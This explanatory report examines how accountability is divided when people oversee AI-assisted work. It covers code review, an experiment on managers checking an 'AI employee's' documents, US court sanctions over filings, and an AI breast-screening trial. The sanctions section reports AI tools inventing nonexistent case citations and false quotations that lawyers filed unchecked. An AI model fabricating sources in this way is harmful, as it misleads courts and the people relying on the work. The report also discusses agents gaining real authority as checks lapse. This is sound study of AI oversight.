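Developers disagreed about whether authors should also say how much of the code AI wrote. One interviewee would check every condition in code written by a person, because people make logic mistakes. Another said that knowing AI wrote the whole change made them ask whether it was the right change. But some found this information unhelpful, or thought it too difficult to say how much AI had written.

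Moving work to authors can relieve a senior engineer even if it saves no time overall. The team with four engineers makes eight AI-assisted changes a day. If authors spend 10 more minutes on each change and the senior engineer can then approve it in 10 minutes instead of 20, the team's total time stays the same. Each author works 20 minutes longer a day, but the senior engineer saves 80 minutes, more than enough to review another seven changes.

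An author can still complete all these steps without understanding the code. He can paste the AI reviewer's comments into the agent that wrote the code, have another AI system write the plan, and submit the result unread. The code may have fewer obvious faults, but the reviewer is again the first person to think about it. She could discover this by asking him a question or two in person before she starts reading, much as Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors question AI researchers about their work. If he cannot answer, she can return the change after spending only a few minutes on it.

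Authors also need a reason to spend the extra time. One interviewee said they needed to merge three pull requests a week, and others said performance reviews may give such numbers more weight. With such a target, an author who reads the code carefully risks looking less productive than one who leaves that to the reviewer. Newman and colleagues recommend measuring quality as well as output, and counting code reviews in performance evaluations.

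Amazon has revised its role guidelines for software engineers since the outages. The new guidelines emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). An engineer there has less reason to use AI just to raise a usage figure, but whether she gains anything by checking AI-written code carefully depends on how her manager judges those results.

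## An experiment in which managers checked the work of an AI employee

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment on whether calling an AI system an "employee" changes how well managers in human resources (HR) and finance check its work. On average, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It did seem to affect managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those surveyed. These managers caught fewer errors, asked for more second reviews and felt less accountable when they believed that an AI employee had done the work.

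Press accounts often leave out the first result. In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, Rogelberg (2026) reports the missed errors as though they applied to everyone who checked an AI employee's work. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass's article for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), does explain that they come from the subgroup.

The researchers work at Boston University and a BCG research institute. Their most detailed account is a March 2026 draft that they marked as preliminary. The public abstract in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) gives the same main results, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports similar ones from a revised version published in July.

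### What makes an AI agent an employee

Wiles and colleagues use the term *AI employee* for an AI agent to which an organisation has given a formal role, such as a set of tasks, access to data or some authority to act. It may use the same technology as an agent used as a tool. Their example is "Heath Ledger", an imaginary agent in a finance department. It has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and recommends whether to pay, but a human manager must approve every payment.

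Some companies hope that such roles will make staff more willing to accept AI. At a conference, two HR executives told Wiles that treating agents as real employees raised productivity, according to Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026). In the researchers' survey, 31% of managers said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate. Rogelberg reports that the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard and manage AI "employees" like people, then withdrew some of the plan after criticism.

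### Five documents and three supposed authors

The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in January 2026. In a second session that month, 857 of them reviewed documents, and 813 of those passed an attention check. HR managers received five job descriptions and finance managers received five budget documents, all with planted errors. Participants had 20 minutes to review as many documents as they could.

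Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of who had written them:

- an AI tool that the manager had used
- "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to the manager
- "Alex", a human employee who reported to the manager

Afterwards the managers decided whether to ask for another review. They also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders, the AI system and anyone else. In the table, each figure for the "AI employee" group is the AI tool group's average plus the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label.

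| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: AI employee | AI agents on chart: AI tool | AI agents on chart: AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 41 | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| Flags that marked a real error, out of 100 | 70 | 68 | 70 | 62 |
| Managers who requested another review, out of 100 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 72 |
| Accountability points managers gave themselves | 59 | 58 | 51 | 42 |
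| Accountability points managers gave the AI | 14 | 17 | 19 | 27 |

Managers missed most of the errors whatever the label. Across the full sample, they missed 59 of every 100, although they knew they were checking documents and had nothing else to do for those 20 minutes. In organisations with AI agents on the organisation chart, the label raised the number missed from 63 to 70 per 100, so dropping it would still leave 63 undetected.

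Across the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents, average accuracy scores for the AI employee and the human employee were almost identical. A gap appears only in organisations that list AI agents. Infobae reported that managers overlooked errors that other managers caught when they thought a person had written the document, but this does not hold for the full sample.

Rogelberg also reports that people assigned an AI employee were more worried about losing their jobs, but in the March draft, the label had no significant effect on job insecurity. In the initial survey, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee did report more insecurity, but that is a correlation and did not come from the experiment.

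### Why some accounts say 16% and others 18%

The 16% fall in "error catching" refers to a score called *F1*, which combines two measures. *Recall* is the share of errors that a manager catches, and *precision* is the share of the manager's flags that mark real errors. The formula is

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*.

Suppose a document contains 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly. Precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is about 0.47. F1 penalises both managers who overlook errors and managers who flag everything.

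Among managers whose organisations list AI agents, F1 fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, or 16%. Recall fell by about the same amount, from 0.37 to 0.30, but this was a 19% drop because recall started lower. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the team, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese news report on another version of the paper, gives 17%. These figures probably all describe the same drop of about seven points, with small differences in the measure or calculation.

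The 18% in BCG's summary almost certainly comes from the subgroup, although the summary attributes it to "a study of more than 1,200 managers" and does not mention the subgroup. The summary also gives shifts in accountability of 9 points away from the manager and 8 towards the AI, which match the subgroup's results in the March draft. In the full sample, those shifts were about 1.5 and 3 points, and recall hardly changed.

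### The colleague who gets the second review

Managers who caught fewer errors also passed on more work for another review. When they could request a review without risking anything, nearly all managers in every group did so. The researchers therefore asked again, this time giving managers who requested a review three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and taking away three if they had caught more than half. Under these conditions, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers requesting a review from 50% to 72% in organisations that list AI agents, a relative increase of 44%.

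Each manager made one decision for all the documents they had submitted. If managers submit equal numbers of documents, colleagues receive 72 of every 100 instead of 50. At four minutes per document (five in 20 minutes), the 22 extra documents take a colleague almost an hour and a half. At 20 minutes each, as in the price-report example, they take more than seven hours.

Whether that time is wasted depends on what the colleague finds. The experiment did not measure second reviews, but a simple calculation shows what might happen. Suppose each of the 100 documents contains one error, and the colleague catches 37% of the remaining errors, like a manager who believes an AI tool wrote the document.

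| Per 100 documents with 100 errors | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the manager catches | 37 | 30 |
| Documents the colleague reviews | 50 | 72 |
| Colleague's time at 4 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| Errors the colleague catches | 12 | 19 |
| Errors that remain | 51 | 51 |

On these assumptions, the second review makes up for the manager's weaker check, so the firm ends up with the same number of errors, but the colleague works 44% longer. If the label also affects the colleague, who then catches only 30% of the remaining errors, 55 errors get through despite the extra work.

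Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that managers were "passing the buck" and creating work for somebody else. Wiles gave HCAMag a similar explanation, that managers think "it's already not my job". The reward scheme allows a more charitable explanation. The average manager caught well under half the errors, so most were right to ask for help. In organisations that list AI agents, the label made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to make the choice that suited their own performance. Some may have known they had checked badly. The firm would still do better if managers checked properly, but a rule that only discouraged escalation could leave more errors in the documents.

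Escalation also broadens accountability, since a colleague who never asked for the drafts may now have to answer for 22 more of every 100.

### Feeling responsible and facing consequences

Wiles explained the label's possible effect to HCAMag by comparing AI to a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve had made the mistake. One manager told the researchers that the manager's organisation has an AI agent named Kevin. Krass reports that when something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

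Sharing the blame in this way can make sense with a human subordinate. A manager can retrain Alex, give him a poor review or move him to other work, and knowing this gives Alex a reason to be careful. None of these measures works on ALEX-3. Wiles and colleagues call the result an *accountability wedge*, a gap between who seems responsible and who can face consequences. In organisations that list AI agents, managers who believed ALEX-3 wrote the documents gave the AI 27 of the 100 points. If a wrong budget caused a loss, someone else would have to bear that share of the blame, because software cannot be held legally responsible.

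The researchers connect this with a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A chief executive may have the right to choose a supplier, but if she always accepts her purchasing manager's recommendation because only he has studied the market, he has the real authority.

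Heath Ledger's manager has formal authority over every payment. She also has real authority if she compares each invoice with the order. But if she has stopped opening the invoices and approves whatever the agent recommends, the agent in effect decides which ones the firm pays, although her name is on every approval and nobody decided to give the agent that power.

The experiment offers some support for this account. The "AI employee" label did not measurably change how much decision-making power managers thought an AI system should have, but it made their checks worse in organisations that list AI agents. Real authority could therefore move to an agent without any change in the official rules. However, Wiles and colleagues measured errors and opinions, not who controlled decisions in an actual workplace.

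Other people may not share a manager's view of who is responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) finds that pairing a person with AI leads people to hold the human more responsible, even when that is unwarranted. Both results can hold, because a manager may feel that ALEX-3 made the mistake while her own manager thinks she should have caught it. She would then check less carefully and still take most of the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

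### How far to trust the subgroup result

The effects come from a fairly small group of managers. If 23% of the 813 managers came from organisations that list AI agents, the subgroup had about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each supposed author. Only 713 managers submitted reviewed documents, so the comparison of errors caught probably involves about 55 people in each group.

The evidence is also stronger for some outcomes than for others. If the label had the same effect in both kinds of organisation, a difference as large as the one in escalation would arise by chance in about one in 250 experiments. The figure is about one in 30 for F1 and about one in 15 for the accountability shifts, so the accountability shifts miss the usual standard of one in 20. Wiles and colleagues applied the same split to more than 20 outcomes, so about one would be likely to meet that standard by chance.

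Luck is a less plausible explanation if the researchers planned the analysis in advance. They registered the experiment before it began, and the public entry, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists error detection and escalation among the main outcomes. It doesn't mention perceived accountability or splitting the results by whether organisations list AI agents on their organisation charts, but the full analysis plan is not public and may include both. The researchers describe accountability as a pre-registered outcome, but do not say this about the split. They balanced the groups by field, by how often managers review work and by how often they use AI, but not by whether their organisations list AI agents.

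Even if the result is real, the organisation chart may not be its cause, because organisations that list AI agents differ from the others in several ways.

| Share of managers | AI agents on chart | No AI agents on chart |
|---|---|---|
| Work at a company with more than 10,000 people | 31% | 17% |
| Are managers, not directors or executives | 43% | 30% |
| Have leaders who describe AI as a teammate | 51% | 24% |
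| Have a direct manager who encourages AI use | 71% | 53% |
| Say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly | 66% | 59% |

Managers in organisations that list AI agents on the organisation chart were more likely than other managers to call themselves thorough, but they caught fewer errors, even when the work was attributed to an AI tool.

Wiles and colleagues tested separately whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or company size could explain the pattern, and none reproduced it. They did not test seniority or encouragement from a direct manager in the same way. They also repeated the analysis with the human employee as the reference group, but this is the same statistical model, so it gives the same figures for the split and adds no independent support.

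The three descriptions differed in more than the author's label. Managers in the AI tool group read that they had "recently started using" it, while ALEX-3 and Alex had each been there for six months. It is reasonable to check a new tool more carefully than an assistant with six months of experience. But the six months alone probably do not explain the result, because managers in organisations with AI agents on the chart did not catch fewer of Alex's errors.

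The experiment also does not show what happens when a company adds an agent to its organisation chart. The researchers randomised the description of the work's author, but each organisation had decided for itself whether to list agents on its chart. To test the effect of listing them, a company with many departments could list its agents in half of them, chosen at random, and compare how many planted errors managers in each half catch six months later.

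### A named owner for each agent

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every agent an accountable human owner. They also recommend that organisations set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work, and use escalation without letting it replace careful checking. Wiles told HCAMag that if an agent does something wrong, its owner should be "the one who's held responsible for it".

Such a rule could reduce confusion, because business leaders disagree about who should answer for an AI agent's serious mistake. In a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 leaders, about a quarter chose the employee using the agent, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure. An earlier Wharton report, which ITPro cites,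 found that a third of enterprises had nobody in a role accountable for AI.

A named owner could also limit the work that errors create for others. Entrepreneur describes a US electronics company where a marketing employee used AI to set and post prices. A mistake in the instructions cut the price of a leading product by 85% for three hours. More than 700 customers ordered it, and the customer-service team spent weeks handling the consequences. The account is not neutral, since it comes from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, but it shows that the people who clean up after an error may not be the ones who answer for it. An owner with authority over the agent could have required a second person to approve any discount above, say, 30%.

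Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, seems to give the opposite advice, that leaders should treat agents more like employees. He means that they should define agents' roles, set clear boundaries, evaluate agents regularly and make accountability explicit, with humans responsible for oversight. Wiles and colleagues would presumably accept most of that. They disagree more about the benefits of likening agents to employees. Fuller expects it to improve adoption, but in the experiment the "AI employee" label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI. About 89% of the AI tool group already wanted to, which left little room for an increase.

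The experiment did not test named owners, and HCAMag's report on the July version presents them as a recommendation, with no evidence about how well they work. The results give some reason for doubt, because managers read that ALEX-3 was their direct report, and those in organisations with AI agents on the org chart still checked its work less well. Being named as its boss was evidently not enough for them. An owner may need to know beforehand that someone will ask how they checked the work, which is one of the conditions under which accountability tends to make people more careful.

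Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the managers that they will have to explain any errors they miss to a senior colleague. They would also need to vary how much work each manager checks. Managers in the experiment spent four minutes on each document and missed most of the errors. At that pace, an agent that drafts 100 documents a week would give its owner 6 hours and 40 minutes of reviewing a week, and five such agents would require more than 33 hours.

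## Court sanctions when lawyers file false citations written by AI

When a lawyer files a document with false citations in a US court, the judge can order everyone whose name is on it to explain, often under oath, what they did and knew. The judges' later rulings on sanctions are unusually detailed records of how an outside authority divides accountability for one AI-assisted document. Unlike surveys and experiments on who people feel is responsible, these rulings show who bore the consequences.

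Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. An AI system can produce a plausible citation to a case that does not exist, or attach an invented quotation to a real case. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (July 2025) reported 144 or more such incidents in the US and 234 worldwide, using an online database kept by Damien Charlotin. This count misses false citations that nobody noticed. It also cannot show how often lawyers make the mistake, because it does not include the AI-assisted documents that were correct.

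### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to most documents that lawyers file in federal civil cases. A lawyer who presents such a document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its arguments. A lawyer can break the rule without meaning to deceive anyone. The judge may impose only the sanctions needed to deter a repetition, and must normally hold the law firm jointly responsible. In 1989 the Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as "personal, nondelegable". Rule 11 therefore addresses the problem of many hands by giving each signer the whole duty.

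Judges can also punish abuses under their *inherent authority*, which does not depend on any particular rule. To do so, they must find bad faith or equally serious conduct.

Supervisors have separate duties under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own rules. Rule 5.1 requires lawyers who directly supervise other lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that they follow the rules, and requires a firm's managers to have measures in place to support this. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for supervising assistants who are not lawyers. The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applied these duties to generative AI, advising managers to set clear policies and supervisors to make sure that people are trained and comply. A supervisor who has made reasonable efforts can satisfy Rule 5.1 even if a subordinate makes a serious mistake,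 but a supervisor who signs the document must also meet the signer's duty.

### Two lawyers who had not seen the motions

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a product liability case in Wyoming, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Rudwin Ayala, drafted motions asking the judge to decide before trial what evidence the jury could hear. He uploaded his draft to an AI tool belonging to his firm, Morgan & Morgan, and told it to add case law. According to LawSites' *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025), the motions cited eight cases that did not exist, and Ayala had not verified the citations.

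The motions also carried the electronic signatures of Ayala's supervisor T. Michael Morgan and of Taly Goody, a local lawyer with her own firm. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming (2025), neither appears to have received a copy before filing.

In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, Morgan (2025) told the judge that he had discussed what the motions should cover but had not helped to write them. He said he trusted Ayala, who had 15 years' experience and had never given cause for concern. Morgan described himself as Ayala's direct supervisor but said he did not oversee all of Ayala's work. He argued that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that such an experienced lawyer would file a motion without trying to check it. He said he would have required a full verification if he had known about the AI.

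Judge Kelly Rankin was deciding what the signatures meant, and he wrote that "blind reliance on another attorney" can violate Rule 11. This defence might have been fair if the only question had been whether Morgan supervised Ayala reasonably. Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case, and he fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. He counted in the lawyers' favour that they had withdrawn the motions promptly, admitted using AI and paid the other side's legal fees. He did not sanction Morgan & Morgan, because it had trained its staff not to use the tool in this way and had since added a further safeguard.

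### Two firms that each relied on the other

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, two law firms worked together for the plaintiff, and each assumed that the other had checked the citations or would do so. The sworn statements attached to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) show how the brief passed from one person to the next.

A partner at Ellis George, busy preparing for a trial, used three AI tools to compile an outline of the argument and emailed it to K&L Gates on 9 April 2025 without mentioning AI. An associate at K&L Gates wrote the brief. He checked the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline, because he had once worked at Ellis George, trusted its standards and believed that someone there had checked them. A K&L Gates partner commented on the draft without checking citations and presumed that Ellis George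 would do so before filing. The Ellis George partner assumed that whoever drafted the brief would check it. His firm filed the brief on 14 April.

About nine of the 27 citations in the brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle this part of the case, could not verify two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. Later that day they sent a revised brief that omitted those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. They did not mention AI until he demanded a fuller explanation.

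K&L Gates argued that it deserved no sanction because none of its lawyers had used AI on the brief or known that anyone else had, and the firm had neither signed nor filed it. The firm also blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they were trained, but this could not prevent a trusted colleague outside the firm from emailing them AI-written text.

Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle" and ordered the two firms to pay a total of $31,100. He sanctioned none of the lawyers personally, because he considered their apologies sincere, and chose not to name all of them in his order. He also disregarded the brief and refused the plaintiff's requests in a dispute over which documents State Farm could withhold, although he acknowledged that she was not at fault.

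Most of the money, $26,100, paid for his work on the problem, including reviewing the defective briefs and holding a hearing. He had done some of the oversight work that neither firm had done. He had found some of the cases persuasive before he looked them up, and he wrote that they had almost ended up in a judicial order.

### A supervisor's unchecked edits

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a supervisor supplied the AI-written citations, and a less senior lawyer signed the motions containing them. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing the former head of Alabama's prison system, and the law firm Butler Snow represented the defendant. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes how William Cranford drafted two motions in May 2025 and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford.

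Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases that supported two points and added the results to two draft motions without looking them up. Five of the citations were false. Cranford read the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. He did not usually check citations that his supervisors had added. Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not review the first motion. He skimmed the second on a Sunday evening and approved it within about 15 minutes. Neither Cranford nor Lunsford knew that Reeves had used AI. Johnson's lawyers discovered the false citations.

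Both motions concerned *discovery*, the exchange of evidence before trial, which Rule 11 does not cover. Judge Anna Manasco therefore relied on her inherent authority and had to decide whether each lawyer's conduct was as serious as bad faith, which she found it was for all three. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings from his firm and the courts. Cranford would have found the false citations with even a spot check. Lunsford had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to, and his senior position made this worse. He had also tried to be excused from the hearing about the false citations.

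Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She ordered them to give a copy of her decision to their clients, opposing lawyers and the judges in all their pending cases. Reeves had taken the blame and hoped she would not punish his colleagues.

Manasco released two other lawyers whose names had each appeared on one of the motions. One had received drafts by email but had not reviewed them, and Cranford had included the other's name by mistake. Goody had not worked on the Wyoming motions either, but she had let someone else use her signature. Manasco saw no sign that the lawyer who received the drafts had let anyone else use their signature.

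### Who paid and who did not

The table shows what each person or firm did and what happened to them.

| Case and person or firm | Part in the document | Knew about the AI? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth*: lead lawyer | Used AI, drafted and signed | Yes | $3,000 fine, removed from case |
| *Wadsworth*: supervisor | Discussed the content, signed unread | No | $1,000 fine |
| *Wadsworth*: local lawyer | Signed unread | No | $1,000 fine |
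| *Wadsworth*: Morgan & Morgan | Provided the AI tool and training | Not applicable | No sanction |
| *Lacey*: Ellis George partner | Used AI, passed on the outline, signed | Yes | No personal sanction |
| *Lacey*: K&L Gates associate | Drafted the brief from the outline | No | No personal sanction |
| *Lacey*: K&L Gates partner | Commented on the draft | No | No personal sanction |
| *Lacey*: both firms | Shared the plaintiff's work | Not applicable | $31,100 between them |
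| *Johnson*: partner | Used AI, added the citations | Yes | Reprimand, removal, bar referral |
| *Johnson*: drafting lawyer | Drafted, signed and filed | No | Reprimand, removal, bar referral |
| *Johnson*: practice group leader | Scanned and approved one motion | No | Reprimand, removal, bar referral |
| *Johnson*: two other lawyers | Had their names on one motion each | No evidence of it | Released |
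| *Johnson*: Butler Snow | Had warned staff and set a policy | Not applicable | Released |

Four of the six lawyers whom the judges personally sanctioned had not known that AI was involved. The judges thus enforced accountability more broadly, mostly based on whether lawyers had allowed their signatures or names on the document.

Judges have disagreed about whether someone who relied on a colleague deserves a lighter sanction than the person who used the AI. Rankin fined the lead lawyer three times as much as the others, while Manasco gave all three lawyers the same penalty. In a case with two co-counsel, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found both at fault but ordered only the one who had drafted the document to pay.

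The rulings also differ on whether to sanction firms. Morgan & Morgan and Butler Snow escaped sanctions largely because they had warned or trained their staff, but K&L Gates had strict rules and still had to pay. Part of the reason may be that its lawyers had a chance to recheck the brief after Wilner's email and resubmitted it with errors. Wilner also preferred to sanction firms rather than individual lawyers, while the other two judges sanctioned the individuals.

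A firm's policy can count against its employees. Butler Snow's warnings helped to clear the firm and to convince Manasco that Reeves had been reckless. The finding against Reeves is reasonable, since he knew the policy and broke it. But because warnings can protect a firm, firms have a reason to issue them whether or not they change how people work.

These lawyers do not fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone very well. The people in her cases had limited control over the failure, while any of these lawyers could have looked up a citation or refused to put their name on the document. The plaintiff in *Lacey* had far less control than any of the lawyers.

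### Can a lawyer be too busy to check?

Lawyers in two of the three cases mentioned their workload. In *Lacey*, the plaintiff's lawyers said they had used AI "to explore time-saving methods during a period of constrained resources". The Ellis George partner said his trial preparation had kept him from producing something more thorough, and mentioned the team's "haste to meet the filing deadline". In *Johnson*, Lunsford said other work had kept him from reviewing the first motion.

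None of this reduced a sanction. Wilner spared the individual lawyers because they had admitted their mistakes, and Manasco described Lunsford's approach as indifference to the truth. The Pennsylvania court meant its sanction as a lesson to lawyers who take "the easy way hoping to meet economic and time goals".

Rule 11 leaves some room for lack of time as an excuse, since it requires only an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances. A lawyer who had an hour to answer an emergency motion could argue that a full check was impossible. The lawyers in these cases would have struggled to make that argument, because checking citations is fairly quick. Checking the 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief at five minutes each would have taken 2 hours and 15 minutes. After Wilner demanded an explanation on 15 April, three of the lawyers each checked the whole brief by 18 April.

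Searching for each case by name would have been much quicker. It might take a minute per case, or 27 minutes for the brief, and would have exposed the two invented cases. But it would have missed several of the other errors, which were false quotations from real cases. Somebody could find those only by opening the decisions and looking for the quoted words.

The judges' impatience with lawyers who blame their workload may not carry over to other jobs. A lawyer can compare a citation with a published source, so missing a false one usually means nobody checked. A senior engineer who approves 160 code changes a month may check every one and still miss a subtle error, because she has no published answer to compare the code with. Punishing her for being too busy would be harder to justify, particularly if her employer set the number of changes she had to approve.

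The judges also sanctioned lawyers and firms without examining how much work the firms had given each lawyer. Wilner and Manasco did not need to, because the lawyers had made no serious attempt to check the citations. But if long hours or billing targets contribute to such errors, fining the lawyer who signed the filing does not address those causes.

### One careful signer or several trusting ones

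One advantage of making every signer fully responsible is that a lawyer who may be fined for a colleague's false citation has a reason to ask about it before signing. Morgan said he would have insisted on verification if he had known about the AI, and he could have found out with a short phone call to Ayala.

The disadvantage of having several signers is that each may expect the others to check. Suppose a lawyer who signs alone fails to check the citations in one document out of ten. If three lawyers sign together, each may feel safe checking only half the time. If their choices are independent, all three will skip the check in one document out of eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is slightly worse than with one signer, even though they do more checking in total. If all three rely on the same trusted colleague, as in *Lacey*, nobody may check.

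Threatening each signer with a heavier penalty should make signers check citations more often, but it can also waste time. If three signers each spent 2 hours and 15 minutes checking the citations in the *Lacey* brief, they would spend 6 hours and 45 minutes in total, mostly repeating one person's work.

A firm could avoid both problems by naming one person to check the citations and having the other signers confirm that the check was done. In their orders, Rankin objected to "blind" reliance, and Manasco criticised Lunsford for not asking someone else to check. Both criticisms suggest that a signer who asks who checked the citations, and how, is in a better position than one who assumes that someone did. But nobody had properly checked the citations in these cases, so the judges did not have to decide whether relying on someone else's proper check would have been enough.

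Cranford's position was harder because the unchecked text came from his supervisor. Lunsford said he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior lawyer's citations. Cranford had the authority to withhold his signature, but doing so would have gone against the group's normal practice and implied that his supervisor's work needed checking. Manasco did not treat this as an excuse. If a firm wants less senior lawyers to question their supervisors' citations, it needs to tell both them and their supervisors that this is expected.

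### What the firms changed afterwards

Butler Snow's general counsel told the court that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify any filing they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it to them. The firm promised to do so, to provide more training, and to add a step before filing in which someone confirms that each cited authority exists, is accurate and is relevant.

Within days, Morgan & Morgan warned all its lawyers that AI can invent citations and added a box to its AI tool. Users must click the box at the start of each session to acknowledge the tool's limits and their own obligations.

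The firms' earlier experience gives reason to doubt that warnings are enough. Morgan & Morgan had trained its lawyers, including Ayala, when it introduced the tool in November 2024, but he filed the false citations within about three months. He later said he had thought the tool could research and draft briefs on its own. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers in June 2023 and required written permission to use AI for legal research, with full checks of the results. Reeves knew about these limits and ignored them. A click box may do little to stop a lawyer who misunderstands the tool or ignores the rules, especially once clicking it becomes a habit. Butler Snow's new step is more promising because it requires someone to complete a task before the document goes out.

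Checking every citation in a filing should also take little time. Butler Snow hired another law firm, Morgan Lewis, to look for further false citations, and a team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. That is about seven per filing, so at five minutes each, an average filing would take a little over half an hour to check, and all 330 would take about 200 hours.

Morgan Lewis found no other invented citations. This reassured Manasco, who decided not to suspend the lawyers, but it also makes the new step hard to evaluate. If about two filings in 330 contained false citations and nothing changed, there would be roughly a one in seven chance that the next 330 contained none. A year without false citations would therefore be weak evidence that the new step works. Neither firm has offered the court a before-and-after measurement of its safeguards.

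It is just as hard to tell whether the sanctions deter other lawyers. Manasco listed earlier decisions with fines mostly between $500 and $5,000, and argued that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". But if lawyers filed enough additional AI-assisted documents, the number of cases could rise even if fines lowered the error rate, as in Naito's example of the agency.

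Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, question whether sanctions as harsh as those in *Johnson* are justified when false citations typically do little substantive harm. They want courts to distinguish reckless lawyers from those who make honest mistakes. In both *Lacey* and *Johnson*, lawyers pointed out that real cases supported the arguments they had backed with false citations. Manasco called this "pure luck" and refused to give credit for it, because that would tempt lawyers who feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations. She also counted as harm the time that Johnson's lawyers and the court had spent on the false citations.

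To find out whether its safeguards work, a firm could record how many false citations its pre-filing check catches and have someone else recheck a random sample of the filings that passed.

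## Breast screening, where AI reduced the reading load

In the Swedish breast screening trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), AI cut the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%, and they found more cancers than they did without it. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI always adds to the work of the people who supervise it. The trial also compared the new procedure with the old one, which the law firms never did with their safeguards.

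Most European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). They can refer a difficult case to a *consensus meeting*, where two radiologists decide together whether to *recall* the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading, or one more cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. That is a lot of work for each extra cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

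### A score that decides who gets a second reader

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022 to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. Examinations that the system failed to process went to two readers as usual.

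Radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn on the marks after reading the images. They were also told to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the interval cancer count from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

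| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Consensus meetings | 1,958 | 2,023 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and recalled 83 more women. The additional cancers account for 76 of the extra recalls, and additional false alarms account for the other seven.

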